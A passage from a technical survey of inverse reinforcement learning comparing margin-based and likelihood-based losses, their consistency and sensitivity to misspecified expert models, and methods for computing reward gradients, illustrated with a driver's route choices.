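In other words, a single output must lie on a shortest route between each pair of the three. Equal penalties fail this condition, and so does the step-counting loss of maximum margin planning when three paths are equally long and share no road, because they are then equally far apart. Nowak-Vila and colleagues do not know whether the condition is also sufficient. They prove consistency for distances measured along the branches of a tree, and for any distance when one output has at least half the probability.

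Nowak-Vila and colleagues also call it misleading to treat a low hinge loss as a good target just because the hinge loss can never be lower than the task loss of the resulting prediction. This bound is usually far from tight. For the new record, always predicting route 1 is wrong on 60 per cent of trips, but the weights that give route 1 a lead of 1 have a hinge loss of 1.2. Minimising the hinge loss therefore gives zero weights, whose hinge loss is 1.

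### How margin methods can respond

Maximum margin planning already allows for imperfect experts through its slack variables, but these don't guarantee an informative solution. The hinge loss is the average slack, so the zero weights for the new record already account for slack.

A modeller can pick a task loss that meets the condition for consistency. Suppose the penalty for predicting the wrong route is the difference in turns between that route and the expert's. Routes 1, 2 and 3 have 0, 1 and 2 turns, so they lie along a line, which is the simplest kind of tree. With this loss, the best weights for the new record are $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, which put route 2 ahead of both other routes by 1.

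These weights are right for the prediction task, because predicting route 2 gives an average error of 0.7 turns, compared with 0.9 for route 1 and 1.1 for route 3. They are much less convincing as a description of the driver, because they imply that the driver enjoys turning and prefers route 2, even though the driver takes route 1 more often. Consistency for a prediction task is therefore a weaker property than recovering the reward.

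**Changing how the margins combine.** The max-min-margin loss, which several groups developed, is consistent for every task loss. The ordinary hinge loss raises each alternative's score by its distance from the route the driver happened to take. The max-min-margin loss considers distributions $q$ over routes and adds the smallest expected task loss that any single prediction $z$ could achieve against $q$:

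$$\max_q \Big[\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,s_\theta(\tau) + \min_z \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,L(z,\tau)\Big] - s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

For the new record with equal penalties, this loss is 0.67 at zero weights and falls to its minimum of 0.6 at $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, where route 1 leads by 1. Summing the margin violations over all the alternatives, instead of taking the largest, also gives route 1 a lead, although Liu showed that the summed loss is inconsistent in general.

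| Loss, with equal penalties | Weights for 6, 3 and 1 trips | Weights for 4, 3 and 3 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | (−0.33, 0.67) | (0, 0) |
| Summed margins | (0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67) |
| Max-min-margin | (−0.33, 0.67) | (−0.33, 0.67) |
| Likelihood | (0.14, 0.83) | (−0.10, 0.19) |

Both repairs take more computation than the hinge loss, which needs only one call to a planner. Summing the violations involves every route, and the max-min-margin loss requires solving a small game at each step. Nowak-Vila and colleagues propose a compromise that restricts $q$ to distributions under which the demonstrated output would be the best prediction. It is consistent for equal penalties, but they leave open whether it can be computed efficiently for particular structured problems. Liu's own repairs were to bound the scores or to cap the hinge loss. Capping stops a badly fitting example from affecting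 the solution once its loss reaches the cap, but it makes the loss non-convex.

The consistency results also show that the hinge loss works when one route has a majority and the robot only has to follow the best route, since the relative popularity of the other routes is then irrelevant. Doğan and colleagues cite Vapnik's argument that learning the decision directly takes less data than first estimating the probabilities behind it.

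Their benchmarks support the margin side more than their circle experiment does. Among the nine machines with linear scores, the one with the ordinary hinge loss was one of the two best overall. On a letter-recognition dataset it reached 76.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.4 per cent for summed margins and 12.8 per cent for a machine whose loss is provably consistent. On a forest-cover dataset it reached 45.7 per cent, compared with 70.6 per cent for summed margins. Consistency theory allows the scores to take any values, but a linear model ties them together, and a consistent loss can perform poorly under that restriction. Most IRL rewards are also linear, so consistency alone is not a good reason to choose a loss.

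### Noisy decisions in inverse optimization

Inverse optimization has a related problem with noisy data. Chan and colleagues point out that the optimality of a decision can be stated in several equivalent ways, and that the choice between them often makes no difference when the fit is perfect. When the fit is imperfect, each can lead to a different loss. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, prove that two established estimators, which minimise the slack needed to make the recorded decisions approximately optimal, converge to the wrong parameters as the data grow. One relaxes the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at an optimum, and the other relaxes a variational inequality.

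This happens because slack measures how much worse a decision is than the best one, whereas the noise changes the decision. In one of their tests, an agent picks $x$ between −1 and 1 to minimise $(\theta + u)x$, where $u$ is a known input between −1 and 1. The true $\theta$ is 1, so $\theta + u$ is never negative and the agent always picks −1. The learner sees this choice with random noise added. If the noise raises the recorded decision by 0.5, the slack is $0.5(\theta + u)$. A smaller $\theta$ reduces the slack for the same error, so minimising the squared slack gives an estimate that is too low. With unlimited data, the estimate is about 0.52 instead of 1.

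Aswani and colleagues propose minimising the squared distance between the recorded decisions and those the model predicts. The table gives the average error in $\theta$ over 100 repetitions.

| Quantity minimised | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from predicted decisions | 0.262 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| Slack in the KKT conditions | 0.869 | 0.826 | 0.817 |
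| Slack in the variational inequality | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.478 |

This linear problem is a severe test because the best decision is almost always at the edge of the permitted range. In a quadratic problem, where the best decision is more often inside that range, the error after 1,000 decisions was 0.006 for the distance method and 0.024 for the KKT method.

The distance method is consistent but NP-hard, so Aswani and colleagues also offer a two-step method. It averages the recorded decisions over similar inputs to remove the noise, then minimises slack on the averages. The minimisation is convex when the parameters enter the model in a suitable way, and the method is consistent if the agent's own problem is smooth and strictly convex.

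These results apply to margin-based IRL only by analogy, because the estimators have no margin and the noise is an error in recording a continuous decision. Thermostat settings can be averaged over similar days, but averaging two different routes does not produce a route. Both approaches share the weakness of using suboptimality to measure fit, since the structured hinge loss also measures how far a demonstration's score falls short of the best.

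### The likelihood depends on its model of the expert

The maximum-likelihood fit reproduced the shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent because two weights can match any three positive shares. The match is therefore no evidence that the driver chooses the way the model assumes. If the driver chooses differently, the fitted weights may be wrong no matter how many trips the learner records.

A constant error in the expert's assumed temperature is often harmless, because it rescales the reward weights without changing their direction. The error matters when part of the reward is known. Suppose an expert chooses between an option known to be worth 1 and another of unknown worth, and takes the unknown option 88 per cent of the time. If the expert's temperature is ½, the unknown option is worth about 2, but a learner that assumes a temperature of 1 would infer a value of about 3.

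A varying temperature is more damaging. Suppose the driver with the original preferences, $(0.135, 0.828)$, is attentive on half the trips and picks a route at random on the rest. The shares become 46.7, 31.7 and 21.7 per cent. A model with a single temperature fits them exactly with weights of $(-0.003, 0.385)$, so a driver who dislikes time on the road now appears indifferent to it. The hinge loss does no better, since route 1 has lost its majority and the best weights are zero. A model with an extra parameter for the share of inattentive trips would describe the driver correctly, but this record is not enough to determine its value, because three shares that add up to 1 give only two equations for three unknowns.

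**Small errors in the model.** Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the expert leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure model error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's true policy and the assumed one, and reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

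Hong and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model of the expert is almost right. For any MDP with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a true policy that is as close to the model as desired in every state and under every reward. Each recorded action is the most likely one under this policy, yet the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the expert's probabilities only at the recorded actions. In their example, an expert with one extreme preference is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval around the recorded action. The interval can be made so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes strong evidence of the extreme preference. Hong and colleagues regard such an expert as contrived.

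Their positive result requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some $c > 0$. The expected error then has a bound proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

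where $\pi^*$ and $\theta^*$ are the true policy and parameters, and $\tilde\pi$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the assumed and inferred ones. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases must not become attractive again later. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. In the driver's case the curvature equals the variance of the features across the routes, which approaches zero as the weights grow and the driver becomes predictable. The bound therefore says little about an expert who almost never varies.

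They also bound the model error from two common human biases. If the expert has false beliefs about the transition probabilities, the bound is proportional to the size of the false belief, with a multiplier of $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $R_{\max} = 1$, this multiplier is at least 20,000, so the guarantee is very weak for tasks with long horizons.

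Their experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated expert could head for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30 per cent chance of going astray. Some experts underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In each case the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the error in the model. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad, when the simulated experts misjudged their engine power or were still learning to play.

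Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the true expert. As they moved the learner's model of the expert from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell steadily. All these tests used a reward with only one unknown number, so they show little about how errors in several weights might offset one another.

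In two theoretical papers, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate study more generally how far an expert can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

People's departures from the best choice are often large and in the same direction, so they don't average out. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference under the correct model of a biased expert with inference under the standard Boltzmann model. In randomly generated MDPs and a simulated driving task, wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model made the inferred reward much worse. This is compatible with the results of Hong and colleagues, whose bound guarantees a small error in the reward only when the error in the model is small.

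A rough model of the expert's bias can be enough. In many cases, a learner given the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choices. For short-sighted experts, even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness improved results significantly. Finding the bias from the demonstrations alone is harder. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn biases from behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

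Margin-based methods also have this problem, even though they don't use a noise model, because they still have to plan. Suppose an expert always chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 ten steps later. With the expert's discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.70 now, so the choice is optimal. A learner that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the later reward at 1.81. To make the expert's choice optimal, the learner has to infer that the later reward is at most 1.1 instead of 2, whether it uses a margin or a likelihood.

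## Computing the likelihood gradient

Margin-based methods update the reward by calling a planner, without differentiating the planner. Likelihood-based methods must compute how the probability of each recorded action changes with the reward parameters, and how much work this takes depends on the model of the expert.

### Derivatives of the optimal action values

In the Boltzmann action model, with confidence $\alpha$, the log-probability of a recorded action has the derivative

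$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta_k} = \alpha\Big[\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial\theta_k} - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,b)}{\partial\theta_k}\Big].$$

The difficult part is the derivative of $Q^*$. Ratia and colleagues point out that the reward affects both how much the agent collects along the way and which later actions are optimal. The Bellman equation also takes a maximum over actions, so $Q^*$ may not be differentiable where two actions tie.

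Suppose that the driver's routes 1 and 2 share their first road and separate at a fork, while route 3 leaves A on its own road. The shared road is then worth

$$Q^*(\text{A}, \text{shared}) = \max\big(-3w_1,\ -(2w_1 + w_2)\big).$$

If $w_2 > w_1$, route 1 is the better continuation and the derivatives with respect to the two weights are $(-3, 0)$. If $w_2 < w_1$, route 2 is better and they are $(-2, -1)$. When the weights are equal, the derivative does not exist. Everywhere else, a small enough change in the weights does not change which route is better, so the derivatives come only from the collected reward, not from a change in policy.

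Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper they first presented in 2007, prove that this holds for any finite discounted MDP whose reward has bounded derivatives. Except on a set of parameters of measure zero, the gradient of $Q^*$ is the solution of

$$\psi(s,a) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,\psi(s',b),$$

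where $\pi$ is any policy that always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. This is the ordinary equation for the action values of a fixed policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. For a linear reward, $\psi(s,a)$ is the feature expectations of an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards.

The proof follows value iteration from a starting guess of zero. If the reward changes at a rate of at most $R$ as the parameters change, and the current estimate of $Q^*$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the next estimate changes at a rate of at most $R + \gamma L$. Repeating this step shows that $Q^*$ changes at a rate of at most $R/(1-\gamma)$. Because this rate is bounded, $Q^*$ has a derivative with respect to the parameters almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is $100R$, so $Q^*$ can be very sensitive to the reward in tasks with long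 horizons.

With weights of $(0.2, 0.5)$ and a temperature of 1, the model gives the shared road at A a probability of 77 per cent, but the driver took it on 90 per cent of trips. This decision contributes $(0.13, 0.26)$ to the gradient of the average log-likelihood. At the fork, the model gives route 1 a probability of 57 per cent, but the driver took it on two thirds of the trips that reached the fork. That adds $(-0.08, 0.08)$. The two contributions sum to about $(0.05, 0.35)$, so the next step raises the penalty on turns by much more than the penalty on time.

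### Policy matching

Neu and Szepesvári derived these derivatives for policy matching, whose squared-error loss is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \mu_E(s)\sum_a\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \hat\pi_E(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$

Policy matching has the same aim as behaviour cloning, but the learner can change its policy only by changing the reward, so it also learns a sensible policy in states the expert avoided. In the driver example, policy matching and maximum likelihood give the same best weights, because both losses are smallest when the model reproduces the observed shares exactly.

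The derivative of $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ contains $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ as a factor. If the model assigns nearly all probability to one action and the expert always takes another, the gradient of the squared loss therefore nearly vanishes and training stalls. This factor cancels in the likelihood gradient, so the correction is still large in this case.

Another difficulty is that many parameter settings can produce nearly the same policy, and an ordinary gradient step depends on arbitrary choices of units. If an engineer records time in minutes instead of hours, the weight on time should shrink by a factor of 60, but its gradient grows by a factor of 60. Neu and Szepesvári correct this with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the policy moves. If $H$ is the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to the parameters, the natural gradient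 is

$$(H^\top H)^{\dagger}\,\nabla J(\theta),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some changes to the parameters have no effect on the policy. With very small steps, the learner then passes through the same policies whatever the units. In two artificial domains, Neu and Szepesvári found their method more reliable and efficient than some earlier ones.

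### Holding the policy fixed

Lopes and colleagues took a shorter route in 2009, which Ratia and colleagues set out in matrix form. They assume that the optimal policy stays the same when the reward changes slightly. Let $P_a$ be the transition matrix for action $a$ and $P_\pi$ the matrix for the optimal policy. If $\phi_{k,a}$ is the vector of feature $k$ for action $a$ in each state, and $\phi_{k,\pi}$ is the same for the policy's own actions, then

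$$\frac{\partial Q^*_a}{\partial\theta_k} \approx \phi_{k,a} + \gamma P_a\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\phi_{k,\pi}.$$

This method agrees with the fixed-point method whenever both use the same greedy policy, although Ratia and colleagues treat it as an approximation. Averaging the fixed-point equation over the policy's actions gives $\psi_\pi = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\phi_\pi$, and substituting this back produces the formula above. The assumption that the policy stays the same is harmless because it holds except at ties. In practice, this method inverts a matrix, while the fixed-point method applies an equation repeatedly and can stop early. Stopping after a single step, which Ratia and colleagues also try, is a real approximation because it ignores everything beyond the next action.

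### Smoothing the maximum

Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the corners instead. They replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with one of two smooth functions. One is the $p$-norm, $(\sum_a Q(s,a)^k)^{1/k}$, which requires positive values. The other is

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k}\log\sum_a e^{kQ(s,a)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta V(s) = \sum_a \frac{e^{kQ(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{kQ(s,b)}}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a).$$

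The derivative at each state is now a weighted average over all the actions, with the best action weighted most heavily. The learner runs one iteration for the values and a similar one for their gradients. When the driver's routes 1 and 2 tie, the average is $(-2.5, -0.5)$, halfway between the two one-sided derivatives. At weights of $(1, 2)$, where route 1 is better by 1, the average is $(-2.73, -0.27)$ for $k = 1$ and almost exactly $(-3, 0)$ for $k = 10$.

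Li and colleagues prove that the error in each maximum shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. The smoothing also changes the model of the expert. When $k = \alpha$, the log-sum version is exactly the soft-optimal policy at temperature $1/\alpha$. As $k$ grows with $\alpha$ fixed, it approaches the Boltzmann action model. A modeller can therefore use $k$ to set how much the expert's planning accounts for randomness in its own later actions.

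### One equation instead of one per parameter

All these remedies still require solving one system of equations for each reward parameter. Computing a gradient therefore takes ten solutions for a linear reward with ten features, which may be acceptable, but a thousand for a neural network with a thousand weights.

Oğuz and Bray (2026), in *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to manage with one. The gradient doesn't require the derivative of every state's value separately, only a particular weighted sum of them. For a fixed policy with rewards $u$, values $V$ and any weights $c$ on the states,

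$$c^\top V = \lambda^\top u, \qquad \text{where}\quad \lambda = c + \gamma P_\pi^\top\lambda.$$

The vector $\lambda$ behaves like a discounted visit count for an agent whose starting states have weights $c$. Summing visits times reward over all states gives the same total as summing starting weight times value. The learner solves for $\lambda$ once, then combines it with the derivative of the reward for each parameter. With a thousand parameters, the gradient takes one solve instead of a thousand, and the matrix of second derivatives takes 1,001 instead of 500,500.

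Oğuz and Bray present this for the economists' model with unobserved shocks. The identity holds for any fixed policy, so it also applies to the equation for $\psi$.

### The backward and forward passes

In the maximum entropy models with linear rewards, the gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected ones, so the learner needs only the model's average visit counts. For a task of $T$ steps under the soft-optimal policy, it computes them as follows:

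1. Set the value after the last step to zero in every state.
2. Work backwards through the steps, computing the soft values $Q_t$ and $V_t$ and the soft-optimal policy $\pi_t$ for each one.
3. Start the visit counts at $D_0(s) = p_0(s)$ and work forwards with $D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$.
4. Add up $\gamma^t D_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and subtract the total from the demonstrated features.

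When each action has a known outcome and there is no discounting, $e^{V_t(s)}$ is the partition function for all the paths that continue from $s$. For the driver at weights of $(0.2, 0.5)$, the exponentiated rewards of the three routes are 0.549, 0.407 and 0.165. After rounding, the backward pass gives totals of $0.549 + 0.407 = 0.955$ at the fork and $0.955 + 0.165 = 1.121$ at A. The driver therefore takes the shared road with probability $0.955/1.121 = 0.85$ and, at the fork, chooses route 1 with probability $0.549/0.955 = 0.57$. The forward pass then gives the same route shares and average features as the earlier direct calculation. With the weights treated as costs, the gradient is about $(-0.02, 0.16)$. The Boltzmann action model gave $(0.05, 0.35)$ at the same weights, so a gradient step would move the penalty on time in opposite directions under the two models.

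### Exact and approximate visit counts

The passes are harder to get right for the original path model. Snoswell and colleagues found that both the algorithm Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 and its 2010 revision only approximate the visit counts, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Most implementations available online follow one of these versions.

The proof uses an MDP in which the agent starts in a random state and every action leads to every state with equal probability. The published forward pass then gives uniform visit counts for any reward. Under the path model, the counts should depend on the reward, because trajectories that happen to pass through rewarding states have higher probability.

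The risky shortcut example shows where the error comes from. In the published algorithm, as in the path model, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time. The algorithm then uses the shortcut's real odds instead of assuming it succeeds, so the agent reaches the state worth −100 on one trip in six. The resulting visit counts match neither those of the path model nor those of the soft-optimal policy.

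Snoswell and colleagues' exact algorithm weights each partial path by the exponential of its reward, times the product of its transition probabilities. A forward pass sums the weights of all partial paths that reach each state after a given number of steps, and a backward pass does the same for the continuations from each state. To get the probability that a trajectory makes a particular move at a particular time, the algorithm multiplies the total weight of the paths reaching the move's starting state by the weight of the move and the total weight of the continuations after it, then divides by the partition function.

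If the longest demonstration has $L$ steps, this takes time proportional to $|S|^2|A|L^2$, because the algorithm has to treat each path length separately. Snoswell and colleagues reduce $L^2$ to $L$ by adding a dummy state that gives no reward and the agent can enter at any time but never leave. Shorter paths then finish in the dummy state, which makes all paths the same length without changing their weights. With 10,000 states, four actions and 100 steps, this lowers the worst-case count from about 4 trillion operations per gradient to 40 billion.

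Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 cells in which the agent slips at random. They measured error as the value lost, under the true reward, by acting optimally for the learned reward. From 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 algorithm. The exact algorithm's error fell to zero with more data only after they removed the demonstrations in which an optimal agent had slipped and failed, about 18 per cent of the total. This fits the path model, which treats chance outcomes as the agent's choices and so counts an accidental failure as evidence about what the agent wanted.

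The exact algorithm therefore solves the problem of computing the path model, but the model itself is still flawed. In a random environment, a learner can avoid both problems by using the soft-optimal policy, for which the ordinary forward pass is exact.

### Neural network rewards

For a reward that is not linear, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log\text{-likelihood} = \sum_{s,a}\big[\nu_E(s,a) - \nu_\theta(s,a)\big]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a),$$

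where $\nu_E$ and $\nu_\theta$ are the average discounted visit counts of the expert and the model. With random transitions, this is exact only if the recorded outcomes occur at their expected rates. The passes stay the same, and the difference in visits becomes the error signal at the output of the network. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, carries the signal back to the weights.

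At the weights used above, the model takes route 1 on 49 per cent of trips, while the driver took it on 60 per cent. If a neural network produced the rewards and gave the same route probabilities, a gradient step would raise the reward of route 1 in proportion to the difference of 0.11, and lower the rewards of routes 2 and 3 in proportion to 0.06 and 0.05. Wulfmeier and colleagues developed maximum entropy deep IRL along these lines, and Gleave and Toyer describe it as one of the first extensions of the framework. It was used to learn rewards in grid worlds from images.

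Backpropagation adds little computation to planning, but it still requires visiting every state. Margin-based learners can use the same method by replacing the model's state visits with those of the best loss-augmented plan.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

When there are too many states to enumerate, or the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate the expected features from sampled trajectories. Suppose it can run some policy $\pi_0$ in the environment. Importance sampling corrects for the fact that $\pi_0$ is not the modelled expert by weighting each sampled trajectory. For the path model the estimate is

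$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\tau)] \approx \frac{\sum_j c_j\,\phi(\tau_j)}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{e^{r_\theta(\tau_j)}}{\prod_t \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The transition probabilities appear in both the model and the sampling process, so they cancel and the learner never needs to know them.

Boularias and colleagues used this idea in 2011 for relative entropy IRL. As Snoswell and colleagues explain, that method modifies the path model by adding a baseline policy. Among the trajectory distributions that match the expert's features, it picks the one closest to the distribution the baseline policy produces. When all trajectories have the same length, a uniformly random baseline gives the original path model.

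The main weakness of importance sampling is its high variance. Suppose the learner samples the driver's three routes equally often, while the model's shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. By a standard measure, 100 weighted samples are equivalent to about 72 drawn directly from the model. If a journey contains ten such independent choices, 100 samples are equivalent to only four. With 50 choices, the learner needs about ten million samples to match a single one from the model. A few trajectories then have nearly all the weight, and the estimated gradient depends on which of them the learner draws.

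Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, reduces the variance by improving the sampling policy as the reward changes. The weights become more equal as the sampling policy gets closer to the modelled expert. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method also represents the reward with a neural network and runs only a few steps of reinforcement learning for each reward update, using the weights to correct for the unfinished policy. Gleave and Toyer write that this made it possible to learn rewards for continuous control tasks with simulated robots.

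This saves planning time but introduces another source of error. If the sampling policy never produces a kind of high-reward behaviour, the estimate omits that behaviour, and no weighting of the samples can correct for this.

### Learning the dynamics from recorded data

In medicine or driving, running a half-trained policy to collect samples may be too dangerous. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, start from two fixed datasets, one of expert trajectories and one of recorded transitions that need not come from an expert. They fit a model $\hat P$ of the environment to the transitions and plan inside it. They add to each reward a term $U(s,a)$ that penalises actions whose outcomes are uncertain under the model, for example because several fitted models give different predictions.

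Fitting the reward then involves two sets of dynamics, since the expert acted in the real environment and the modelled policy acts in $\hat P$. Zeng and colleagues show that the log-likelihood splits into

$$L(\theta) = \hat L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[\sum_{s'}V_\theta(s')\big(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $d_E$ is the distribution of states and actions that the expert visits. The surrogate $\hat L$ is the expert's expected return, including the penalty, minus the soft value of the starting state. The learner can optimise it using the expert's trajectories and simulated ones. It does so by alternating a policy improvement with a reward update, instead of planning to completion each time.

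The remaining term depends on errors in $\hat P$ only where the expert goes, so the transition data needn't cover the whole environment. The amount of data the guarantee requires grows with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits and with the square of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Increasing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 raises that square by a factor of about 120. The guarantee applies to the fitted reward's likelihood and does not by itself show that the reward is close to the true one.

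The penalty could also affect how the learner interprets the expert. Few transitions are recorded in places that everyone avoids, so the model will be uncertain there. The penalty then accounts for part of the expert's avoidance, leaving less for the learned reward to account for.

### Estimating the choices before the reward

Hotz and Miller's conditional-choice estimator avoids most of the planning by starting from an estimate $\hat\pi$ of the expert's action probabilities. With a linear reward, it then solves

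$$R(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_b\hat\pi(b \mid s')\,R(s',b).$$

This is Neu and Szepesvári's equation with the expert's estimated policy in place of the greedy one, so $R$ does not depend on the reward weights. The soft action values are

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top R(s,a) + Q_\varepsilon(s,a),$$

where $Q_\varepsilon$ is the expected value of the unobserved shocks on later choices. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, the learner solves one system for each feature and one for $Q_\varepsilon$ at the start. After that, fitting $\theta$ is an ordinary logistic regression with no planning inside it.

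The driver's fork shows the method at work. Of the nine trips that reached it, six continued on route 1 and three on route 2. Their log ratio gives $w_2 - w_1 = 0.693$. A trip on the shared road therefore has an average time of 2.67 and an average of 0.33 turns, and the later choice adds an expected shock of 0.637. At A, the driver took the shared road nine times as often as route 3, and $\log 9 = 2.197$, so

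$$(4 - 2.67)\,w_1 + (2 - 0.33)\,w_2 + 0.637 = 2.197.$$

Solving the two equations gives $(0.135, 0.828)$, the same weights as maximum likelihood, without computing an optimal policy.

The agreement is exact because the model can reproduce every share in this record. In larger problems, the method depends on estimated probabilities that are unreliable in states the expert rarely visited. Its estimates are also less precise than those of full maximum likelihood. Aguirregabiria and Mira addressed this in 2002 by using the fitted model to update $\hat\pi$ after each fit, then fitting again. If the repetitions converge, the result matches that of the full nested method.

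**Non-linear rewards.** Oğuz and Bray argue that, contrary to common belief, conditional-choice estimators do not always avoid the nested loop. When the reward is not linear, $\theta$ no longer separates from the value equation, so the learner has to solve that equation again for every $\theta$ it tries. Their unnested estimator replaces the likelihood objective with conditions that hold at the true parameters, where the log ratios of the expert's action probabilities equal the differences in action values. It takes random weighted sums of these conditions, using slightly more sums than there are parameters, and minimises the squared errors. Each sum needs one vector $\lambda$, which the learner computes beforehand and can reuse for any $\theta$.

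Oğuz and Bray report that this approach cuts the time between updates of a neural network from hours to seconds. Starting the search from 1,000 points takes only 7.7 times as long as from one, which helps because a neural network may have many local optima. The initial computation still grows with the size of the network, since a thousand weights require more than a thousand solutions. Oğuz and Bray also prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters as data accumulate, provided the data and model identify those parameters.

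*Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) works in rounds, each time replacing the value equation with a linear approximation around the previous estimate. The matrix of the resulting system stays the same while the optimiser tries new parameters, so the learner can prepare it once per round.

**Unknown transitions.** *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers two methods from 2025 that need no transition model. Adusumilli and Eckardt estimate $R$ and $Q_\varepsilon$ from recorded transitions using temporal differences, a reinforcement learning technique that compares a state's predicted value with the reward and predicted value one step later. They expect their method to be somewhat less precise than the traditional estimators when a correct parametric model of the transitions is available, but to do better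 than them as that model becomes more complicated. Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network for the action values and another for the expected value of the next state. The reward is the action value minus the discounted expected value of the next state. GLADIUS also needs a known reward for one action in each state, because the expert's choices reveal only differences between action values.

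### The cost of a margin step

The margin-based learner needs much less computation than any of these methods when the problem has a fast planner. On a road map where each turn has a known outcome, A* may find the best loss-augmented route by examining only a small part of the network. The likelihood gradient depends on every route with non-negligible probability, so computing it exactly requires covering far more of the map.

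| Method | Work for each reward update |
|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | One planning call per demonstration |
| Boltzmann action model | Planning, then at least one linear system |
| Maximum entropy | A backward and a forward pass |
| Importance sampling | Sampled trajectories, and usually some policy training |
| Conditional choice, linear reward | No planning after the initial solutions |

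The difference is greatest when finding the best option is easy but summing over all the options is hard. A computer can quickly find the best way to assign a hundred workers to a hundred jobs, but no known method quickly computes the exact partition function over all the assignments. Ratia and colleagues note that the max-margin approach to structured problems began as a response to intractable likelihoods like this one. They argue that IRL is different because its likelihood has good approximations.

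The advantage of the margin step mostly disappears in a small MDP with random outcomes. The planner can't return a single path, so the margin-based learner has to compute values for the states the agent might reach, then work forwards to find how often its best plan visits each one. The maximum entropy learner makes the same two passes, but uses the logarithm of a sum where the margin-based learner uses a maximum.

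## Convergence and convexity

An IRL method can miss the expert's reward because its algorithm stops short of the best fit to the demonstrations, or because the best fit is itself wrong. More computation helps with the first problem, and more demonstrations may help with the second. Neither helps the margin method with the driver whose trips split 40, 30 and 30 per cent between the routes, because zero weights still minimise the hinge loss.

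### Subgradient steps on the margin objective

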